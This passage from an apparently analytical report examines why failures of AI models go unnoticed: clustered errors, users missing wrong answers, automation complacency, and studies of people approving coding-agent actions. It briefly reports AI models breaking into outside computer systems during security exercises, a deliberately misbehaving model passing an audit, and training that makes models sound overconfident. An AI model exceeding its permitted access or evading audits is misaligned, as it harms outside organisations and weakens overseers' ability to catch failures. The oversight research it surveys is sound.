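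If errors were spread evenly, testers would find them with a large sample. A model that got one question in 1,000 wrong at random would make about ten errors in 10,000 questions, and would have about a one in 22,000 chance of making none. A clean record would then be strong evidence of a lower error rate. Schneier and Sanders instead thought that the randomness made models hard to trust, and suggested asking the same question in several ways and combining the answers. That works well for scattered errors but not for the dosing error.

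Schneier and Sanders also mentioned systematic failures that do not fit their general claim. Models tended to guess familiar place names when asked about more exotic places, and some recalled the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Errors spread evenly over topics can still cluster by some other feature. For example, an error that occurs only in the middle of long documents will turn up in documents about any subject.

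More recent research has found clusters of errors. Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026), in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, studied five fairly small open models on four tasks, including writing TypeScript programs. They collected each model's failed outputs and had a larger model write simple rules to recognise the recurring mistakes. The rules caught 99.3% of the smallest model's TypeScript failures, and the best three rules alone caught 75.2%. They caught only 4% of another model's TypeScript failures, perhaps because its errors were more scattered or because the method missed the pattern.

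Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* that models often make systematic errors on particular subsets of data, such as toxic comments about one demographic group. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects other studies in which a few kinds of error account for most failures. In one, two error types made up 86.35% of the failures on a programming benchmark. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because one of the two types is the message that appears whenever a program returns the wrong result in a test, which can happen for many unrelated reasons.

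Together these studies are strong evidence that errors sometimes cluster, so a sample of questions may miss a whole group of them. The studies do not show how common hidden clusters are. Kim and colleagues, for instance, identified failures in TypeScript with a compiler, a program that automatically rejects invalid code. A researcher can find a cluster this way only if something can already recognise its members as errors.

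### Whether wide use exposes what testers miss

Even if testers miss a cluster of failures, millions of users might find it. They ask about things that no tester would think of, and in 2025 they quickly noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview also supports this objection. Before letting staff use the model as an agent, the company spent 24 hours testing it for signs of dangerous behaviour. The most worrying behaviour emerged only after those tests, while Anthropic was monitoring staff's use of the model. The company relies more on such monitoring than on audits to find misbehaviour that occurs only in narrow circumstances, partly because one of its audits failed to detect a model that it had trained to misbehave.

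People who use a model will expose a failure only if they recognise it, and often they show no sign of doing so. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 62,557 of them as containing a failure. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the user's reaction made the failure clearly visible in only 12%. Sometimes ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. In other cases it answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant.

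The figure of 79% probably exaggerates how often users were fooled. Many left after a bad answer, and some of them may have noticed the problem. In 63% of all conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never replied to the model's answer. In the longer conversations, the proportion of invisible failures was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to newer models, which failed much less often. Most of those failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to react. Still, a user who notices an error and leaves without comment gives the developer no more information than one who believes the answer.

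Developers can look for failures without waiting for complaints, as Potts and Sudhof did by having an AI model label the conversations. But that model was much more capable than the ones it was judging, and Potts and Sudhof point out that developers monitoring their best models would not have a much more capable model to use as the judge. A judge that shared the dosing model's mistaken rule would approve the 50 mg dose.

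Records can also go unread for months. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The company discovered them by searching old transcripts. Its first search missed a January incident, which it identified only after finding more transcripts in August. Its audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had done better on Anthropic's behavioural tests than most earlier Claude models.

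The victim of a break-in can recognise it once somebody points it out. But the ten patients a year who receive 50 mg are already ill, and a doctor who sees one of them get worse may blame the failing kidneys.

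## The case that test results are not what people's trust rests on

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash probably doesn't know how well it scored on medical questions. People who hold the third view think this is typical, so they reject premise 2, that people take a search that finds no failures as a sign of reliability. Some of the evidence is about people who distrust AI however well it performs, and some is about people who rely on it despite its well-known failures.

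### People who reject the better forecaster

Statistical formulas often predict better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. People often choose the human anyway, and the paper reports five experiments, with about 2,400 participants, to find out why.

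In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They had to predict how successful real students had been from information such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made the same predictions. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group saw how 15 of the model's predictions had turned out, another made 15 predictions and saw how those had turned out, and a third saw both. The fourth group saw nothing.
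2. Each participant chose whether to use the model's predictions or their own for ten more students.
3. A participant earned $1 each time the chosen prediction came within five percentiles of the student's true rank.

"Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and relying on a human's. The model was more accurate in all five. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

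So a good record can fail to increase trust, and can even reduce it, but the record in these experiments contained obvious errors, because nobody can predict a student's career exactly. A language model with a clean record would show people no errors, and people who had seen no errors were more willing to use the experiments' model. Algorithm aversion therefore supports the third view less than it first appears to. People might still be averse to a model with a clean record if they had already seen an older one fail.

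A follow-up experiment supports the view better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts even slightly. The algorithm's record was no better, but people had some control over the result. A hospital might persuade reluctant doctors to use the dosing model by letting them adjust each dose by 5 mg. But when the model wrongly recommends 50 mg, a doctor could lower the dose only to 45 mg, which is still nearly twice the right one.

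*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes later studies that found the opposite of aversion, "algorithm appreciation", in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's on various analytical tasks. It suggests that aversion arises because people expect machines to be perfect, and so treat any error as proof that the machine doesn't work, while they blame a person's error on circumstances. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Aversion thus arises in some situations and is not a general attitude to machines.

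### What people tell pollsters

Surveys in 2026 found a lot of distrust. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March telephone poll that asked 1,397 American adults how often they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI". Only 3% said almost all of the time and 18% most of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% hardly ever. Even among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, just a quarter trusted it most or almost all of the time.

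Another question in the poll comes close to testing premise 2. Respondents had to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Wanting both is sensible if the human and the AI make different mistakes, and it still gives the AI a part in every diagnosis, so the result doesn't necessarily show a lack of trust in AI, as one of the university's computer scientists interpreted it. The poll had no version of the question without the proof of accuracy, so it cannot show how much the proof affected people's answers.

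Other polls measure attitudes less directly related to reliability. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Someone could think AI is developing too quickly because it works very well and threatens their job. Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk, although about a quarter of adults used chatbots daily.

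NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. But trust in AI hardly changed in Quinnipiac's polls over roughly the same period.

Software developers are a useful comparison because they use AI heavily and can often check its work by running the code. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that AI tool use among developers in its annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*.

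| Group and period | Use of AI | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, April 2025 to March 2026 | Use for research rose from 37% to 51% | Stayed at about 21% |
| Developers, 2024 to 2025 | Rose from 62% to 79% | Fell from 43% to 33% |
| Developers, 2026 | 83% | No comparable figure |

The figure of 83% comes from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a software training company's summary of the latest results. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces a huge increase in trust, with 87% of respondents having "some level of trust" compared with 31% the year before. This is probably not a real trend, because the two figures seem to come from different sets of answers. The 2026 survey asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 of them chose as follows:

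- 48.0% trusted it when they could easily verify the output.
- 16.3% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only.
- 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.
- 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.
- 0.5% were unsure or did not use AI.

The 87% includes everyone in the first three groups as well as the 6.6%. A developer who checks every line could honestly choose the first answer without trusting the code enough to stop checking it. Our World in Data points out that the respondents volunteered for the survey, so they may not represent developers in general.

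The surveys therefore show AI use rising while reported trust stays the same or, among developers in 2025, falls. This fits the third view, but the same pattern could appear if people had good reasons to use AI for tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot.

### Lawyers who kept citing invented cases

Lawyers have good reason to check an AI system's answers. A model can invent a court case, an opponent or judge can look it up, and the lawyer who cited it may be fined. Publicity about these incidents has not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. By spring 2026 the rate had levelled off at about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

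In April the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs repeatedly cited cases that did not exist. After someone pointed out an invented case in one filing, the lawyer promised not to do it again but, a justice noted, cited more invented cases at the end of the next sentence.

These lawyers relied on AI when it was already known to invent cases, so their trust can't have rested on a lack of known flaws. But the database does not show how common their behaviour is. It includes people who represented themselves and might not have known about the problem. It also leaves out lawyers who looked up every case and removed the invented ones before filing. If lawyers' use of AI grew while the number of court decisions about invented cases stayed level, the typical user may have become more careful.

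Warning people about a language model's flaws can change their behaviour on one task but not on another. In an experiment described in Scientific American, researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT often summarised academic sources inaccurately and struggled with complex mathematics. The students then used it for related tasks. Those who had heard the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to check them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students said they already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said they had too little time to check.

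People may also defer to a machine that has no useful record. In another experiment described by Scientific American, participants looked at images, decided whether each showed civilians or enemy combatants, and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so nothing in its performance could have justified deferring to it. The participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they usually reversed them when the robot disagreed. The missiles were simulated and the adviser was a robot rather than a chatbot, so the result may not carry over to a doctor using a dosing model.

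### The effect of confident wording

People may rely on a model because of how it sounds rather than because of its record. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They asked 25 people to name capitals that few players know, such as Palau's. For each question, participants saw only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on confident-sounding replies nearly 90% of the time and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the reply sounded unsure.

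They also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", nearly 90% of the time. Most answers are plain. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models in 2023 without asking about certainty, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of confidence or doubt. The dosing model could therefore be believed without expressing confidence, just by writing "50 mg".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, repeated the game with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. Rathi and colleagues also measured how often OpenAI's model GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded very sure of its answer, using a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a person would rely on a confident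 wrong answer:

| Language | Confident replies people relied on | Confident answers that were wrong | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o expressed doubt more often in Japanese than in English, but the participants took less notice of the doubt when it was in Japanese, so the more cautious wording gave them little protection.

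The risk estimates are rough, since the two rates come from different sets of questions. It is also debatable whether the English speakers relied too much on confident replies, since they accepted about two-thirds of them, while GPT-4o's confident English answers were right 89% of the time. Accepting such answers may be reasonable for trivia but reckless for drug doses. Participants also saw only the first words of a reply to a very hard question, so they had little to judge except its wording. The experiments show that confident wording strongly affects people who have little else to judge by, but not that it would outweigh a test record.

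Training may increase the effect. Zhou and colleagues examined the human ratings that developers use for RLHF and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. A model trained on such ratings can learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate. People would then rely on it more, regardless of what testers had found.

### A record that is unnecessary or not enough

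Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and a language model that recommends doses. Fifty would use the model without asking about tests, because it is fast, cheap and clear. Thirty would refuse to use it however well it did in tests. The other 20 would use it only if testers had found no flaws. A clean record would raise the number of users from 50 to 70, but it wouldn't change the decisions of the first 80 doctors.

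The doctors in the first group would prescribe 50 mg even if nobody had ever tested the model. Premise 2 is false of them, but they can still rely on the model more than the evidence supports, so hidden failures remain a concern. The remedy would have to be different, because a report on the limits of the tests would do little for doctors who never read test reports. Requiring a pharmacist to approve each dose could protect their patients.

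The argument fails altogether for the 30 who refuse, because they do not trust the model too much, and if it makes fewer errors than they do, they trust it too little.

How far the third view succeeds depends on the size of the remaining group, the 20 doctors waiting for a clean record, and the evidence is not enough to determine that size. Test results may affect trust even if wording and convenience do too. To find out, researchers would have to tell some people that testers had found no flaws, tell others nothing, and keep everything else the same. The studies of aversion and confident wording did not make this comparison.

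Some experiments suggest that people do respond to a system's record. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants turned away from a model after seeing its errors. In a Wharton experiment reported by Scientific American, people deferred less to a faulty AI when they were told after each question whether they had answered correctly. Paying them for correct answers also reduced deference, but neither measure eliminated it. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round version of their game in which players learned the right answers. Five confident errors in the first 20 rounds lowered players' scores even in later rounds, after the agent's confidence had become a reliable guide again. In all these experiments, people were reacting to visible errors, and they might still hardly notice a record without any.

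### People who choose a model for others

Defenders of the original argument can also object that surveys measure the wrong thing. Quinnipiac asked about "AI" in general, which includes fake videos as well as chatbots, and 28% of its respondents had shared a video before learning that AI had made it. Someone could distrust AI in general and still accept a dose recommended by the hospital's model without checking it, or claim to trust AI and check every answer. Data on how often people approve an AI agent's actions without reviewing them would be better evidence of what people do.

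People often use a model that someone else chose. A patient takes a tablet without reading about the trials, partly because a regulator has read about them. Similarly, a hospital committee might compare several dosing models, pick the one with the fewest failures in testing and decide that pharmacists no longer need to check its doses. The 30 reluctant doctors might then have to use it. A survey would find that few of the doctors and patients had thought about test results, although those results had determined which doses the patients received.

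There is some evidence that professionals do take performance into account. Anthropic's staff gave Claude Mythos Preview more access and less supervision because they found it reliable, though they judged this from their own experience as well as formal tests. Developers also appear to consider how much damage an error could do. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who used AI for development mainly used it to write code in areas they knew, and only 20% used it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

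Hospital committees and regulators may be even more careful, since examining test results is part of their job. But the polls and experiments did not measure how they would treat a model in which testers had found no flaws. They may also neglect that part of their job. Lawyers are supposed to check citations, but hundreds of court decisions each quarter concern people who did not.

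## Whether people check less when they see no errors

Premise 3 of the argument is that people check a model less once they think it is reliable. By 1976, NASA's scheme for classifying aircraft incidents had a term for similar behavior in pilots. It used "complacency" for crews who had stopped watching a system because they wrongly assumed that all was well. Psychologists measured the effect in experiments in the early 1990s.

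### Automation that fails at a steady rate

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to operate a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, the computer watched four gauges for malfunctions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had described the procedure in more detail the year before, for an experiment with 24 adults:

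1. In every ten-minute block, the pointers on the gauges drifted away from the centre 16 times in all.
2. If the computer detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds.
3. If the computer missed the malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunctions it missed. For one group, the computer detected the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 or nine of the 16. For the other group, the number alternated between 14 and nine.

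People in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automatic detection for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up. The two groups had been equally good at watching the gauges by hand, and they did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the difference isn't explained by skill or by effort spent on the other tasks.

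Within the constant group, complacency did not differ significantly between people whose computer missed two malfunctions in each block and those whose computer missed seven. People became complacent even when the computer missed nearly half the malfunctions, as long as it did so at a steady rate. A clean record is as steady as a record can be, so a model with one might produce even more complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues expected the problem to persist at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test a system that reliable.

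But when people in the 1993 experiments had nothing to do except watch the gauges, they caught failures very efficiently, and the computer's reliability had no effect. A pharmacist whose only job is to check the model's doses may therefore stay alert for longer than one who also answers the telephone and serves patients.

### Errors that people rarely meet

A better model also makes each remaining error harder to notice, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target of a visual search was present. People missed 7% of targets when one was present half the time, but 30% when one was present only 1% of the time, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

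Suppose people search 1,000 images at each of these rates. They miss 35 of 500 targets in the first set and three of ten in the second. They are about four times as likely to miss each target when targets are rare, but they miss far fewer in total. Similarly, if a developer makes a model's errors 50 times rarer and its users become four times as likely to miss each one, the users are still much better off, provided they don't also give the model more dangerous work.

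The usual explanation is that people stop looking too soon. After many images without a target, they inspect less of each one before deciding that nothing is there, as *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers, who search for rare targets every day. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

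Obvious remedies don't help much either. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased detection of rare targets. It involved inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

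The ten dosing errors a year occur at one-fiftieth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's experiment. A pharmacist who knew the correct rule and missed 30% of them would let three through, and the share missed might well be higher when errors are this rare. But a pharmacist who had learned the wrong rule, unlike the people in search experiments, would not know what to look for.

### What users of coding agents do

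Coding agents provide evidence from ordinary work with language models. They edit files and run commands on a user's computer, and often ask for permission before each action. The user can approve actions one at a time or let the agent proceed without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use the company's agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. So as people gain experience, they more often let the agent run without approving each step, even if they tell pollsters that their trust in AI has not grown.

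More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions' experience. A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next pause. Anthropic concludes that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

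That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how many errors people catch. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or had changed what they wanted. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, only about three turns in 100 ended with a user supplying context or a correction.

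Anthropic mentions other possible causes of both trends. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people discovered the setting they wanted. The figures probably also reflect which users kept using Claude Code. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

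### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Six months later, Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

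Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In "auto mode", a second program reviews each action in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what premise 3 predicts, since each harmless request adds to a clean record. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, before they had seen many harmless requests. They may have been used to approving requests from earlier use of such agents, or may never have read them closely. Anthropic does not say whether it set the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 requests before seeing it may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

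Combining the two kinds of review would have helped less than their separate catch rates suggest. People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their chance of catching a command had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, which is a small example of a shared blind spot.

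Anthropic also reported that, in ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. The requests were already switched off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands.

People could approve 97% of requests and still be careful. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that people object when they consider a decision worth their attention. But they may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

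The study with paid testers has two serious limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the test, where they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, and people may be more careful with their own code. The company also published the results to argue for its own product. Its announcement explained why auto mode would become the default and promoted the extra work that customers get done with it. The count of 143 is still hard to dismiss, because the commands were meant to be obvious and the testers knew they were being assessed.

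### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

People have more reason to trust a model when they can't judge its answer themselves. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The result was encouraging for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman's team thought participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

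In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that, on a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. Participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

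A person who follows this rule can score higher than either the person or the model would alone. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses a quarter of the other 60 correctly, for a score of 55. The model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the score is 40 plus 45, or 85. The person corrects the model's ten errors on familiar questions but accepts all 15 of its errors on unfamiliar ones. If the model improved until it was wrong only about things the person didn't know, the person would correct none of its errors.

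The transcripts don't prove that people followed this rule, because harder questions might lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern was also absent from a second task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. They could seldom have known the answers themselves, so the rule would have been little use there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who answered questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants said how likely they thought each was to be correct, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The researchers had told them that the model was correct most of the time but not always. It was correct 75% of the time.

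After this research, participants were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But they ended up right on 74% of questions, or 73% if the model had also suggested what to look up, and they could have scored 75% by accepting every answer. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided" because AI was usually right.

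That participant was reasoning from the model's record, much as premise 2 describes. This was defensible, since the model was right three times in four and the participant could not settle the legal question. Becoming surer after 20 minutes of research that was unlikely to reveal a mistake was less defensible. Domain experts judged that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

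The model in this experiment dates from 2023 and the participants were not specialists, so experts with a current model might behave differently. People can also do better when the work is arranged differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, in which debates about scientific and technological discoveries helped people abandon wrong answers. Those who had been least confident benefited most. A debate shows people the case against an answer, whereas Recchia's participants had to find it themselves.

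### Why people check less

There are at least four explanations for why people approve so much. They differ in what ought to make people check again:

| Explanation | What people are doing | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Losing attention as the work goes on | A rest |
| Saving effort | Skipping checks that seem not to be worth the time | Higher stakes or more time |
| Monitoring | Watching results instead of approving steps | Signs of trouble in the results |
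| Learned trust | Expecting success because they have seen success | A visible failure |

An experiment with a coding agent helps to separate them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. On two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. On two others, it wrote code that failed the automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. On the remaining two, its code passed the checks but contained a silent defect, such as ignoring refunds when calculating a customer's balance. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

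Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by a single correct task. This closely fits learned trust, in which a failure makes people suspicious and a success reassures them, but the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and participants fixed silent defects about as often before any visible failure as after one (39% and 40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

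Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation. One correct task is too little work to tire anyone, and the same participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. By then they had seen the results of their first three tasks, which some said made them check more thoroughly, though practice may also have helped. In the flight simulator, both groups worked for the same length of time, but only one became complacent. Anthropic's study can't rule out fatigue, because every tester saw a run of harmless requests. Ruling it out would have required a second group whose agent occasionally made a visible mistake.

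People do save effort on purpose. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed called careless acceptance "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, and a participant in the experiment had checked less because the tasks felt unimportant. People also rejected plans at a high rate, and those who had only the gauges to watch performed well. Both results suggest that people put their attention where they think they need it.

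However, someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the result. Participants failed to fix 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did rate themselves as less thorough on the tasks where they missed the defect, so they had some idea of how much they had checked, but they didn't lower their confidence to match. Saving effort is only rational if people know roughly how much accuracy they lose by it, and these participants apparently didn't.

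In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was right. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour among 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave them planted misinformation (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*). Some who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated over an answer and asked a follow-up question, but still accepted the answer. These failures belong partly under premise 4, since more checking of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

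The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that experienced users have moved to monitoring. It does not show that they catch as many failures as they would by approving each step, and Anthropic's figures do not include the failures that users missed. Monitoring can work well for code that crashes, but it would do little to catch code that runs, passes its checks and calculates the wrong balance, unless the user later compared the balance with the customer's refunds.

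Learned trust has the best support of the four, because both the flight simulator and the coding tasks varied what people had seen of a system's performance. Interviews also support it. One user described examining an agent's work at first, then leaving it alone after deciding that it did the job well. Yet people can also rely on a system without any good experience of it, perhaps because a fluent answer is enough to make them feel that they know. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong, but access to it nearly stopped participants from answering "I don't know". They also reported more confidence in their answers, even though those answers were more often incorrect.

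### When the checkers lose the skill to check

A visible failure or higher stakes might make people attentive again, but neither will restore knowledge they have lost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents gradually takes away the abilities people need to supervise them. The paper builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

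Mitchell and colleagues argue that frequent requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Over time, they argue, people also lose the habit of working problems out for themselves, and beginners may never acquire it. A pharmacist who has let the model calculate doses for years could read every recommendation with full attention and still not remember that two dose reductions combine. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which developers may end up training models on careless approvals.

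They recommend that developers build deliberate pauses into agents, and that employers rotate the agents' supervisors and give them regular practice at doing the work unaided. Their position paper relies on other people's studies of lost skill, which vary widely in the work and the length of use. The evidence that people's attention drops within an hour is much more direct than the evidence that their skill declines over years of using language models, which have not been in wide use for long.

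## How communities turn a failed search for flaws into confidence

One careless user does little harm if somebody else is still checking. A hospital that adopts the dosing model may count on the developer, a regulator and other hospitals to have looked for errors too. Premise 2, that people take a search that finds no flaws as a sign of reliability, therefore also applies to groups. A community comes to trust something because many people could have found a flaw in it and nobody has reported one. How justified that trust is depends on how many of them looked, whether they could have recognised the flaw, and whether anyone would have listened to them.

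### How confidence outgrows the checking

In a large group, each member can leave the checking to the others. Suppose 20 engineers read a safety report and each one, knowing there are 19 others, has a one in 20 chance of checking the hardest calculation. The chance that nobody checks it is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. With 2,000 readers who each have a one in 2,000 chance of checking it, the figure is about 37%. The extra readers add nothing if their presence makes everyone else check that much less, but an outsider sees only that 2,000 engineers have read the report without objecting.

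People also accept something because others before them did. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that this can mislead a group even if every member reasons correctly. Economists call the result an information cascade.

Suppose hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt the dosing model, which is as likely to be flawed as sound. Each hospital runs its own trial, which is right 70% of the time, and sees earlier hospitals' decisions but not their trial results. If the combined evidence from those decisions and its own trial is evenly balanced, the hospital follows its own trial.

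1. The first hospital's trial goes well, so it adopts the model.
2. The second hospital's trial also goes well, so it does the same.
3. The third hospital's trial goes badly. But it can infer that the first two went well, which makes two good results against one bad, so it adopts the model anyway.
4. The fourth hospital learns nothing from the third, which would have adopted the model whatever its trial showed. It is therefore in the same position, and so is every hospital after it.

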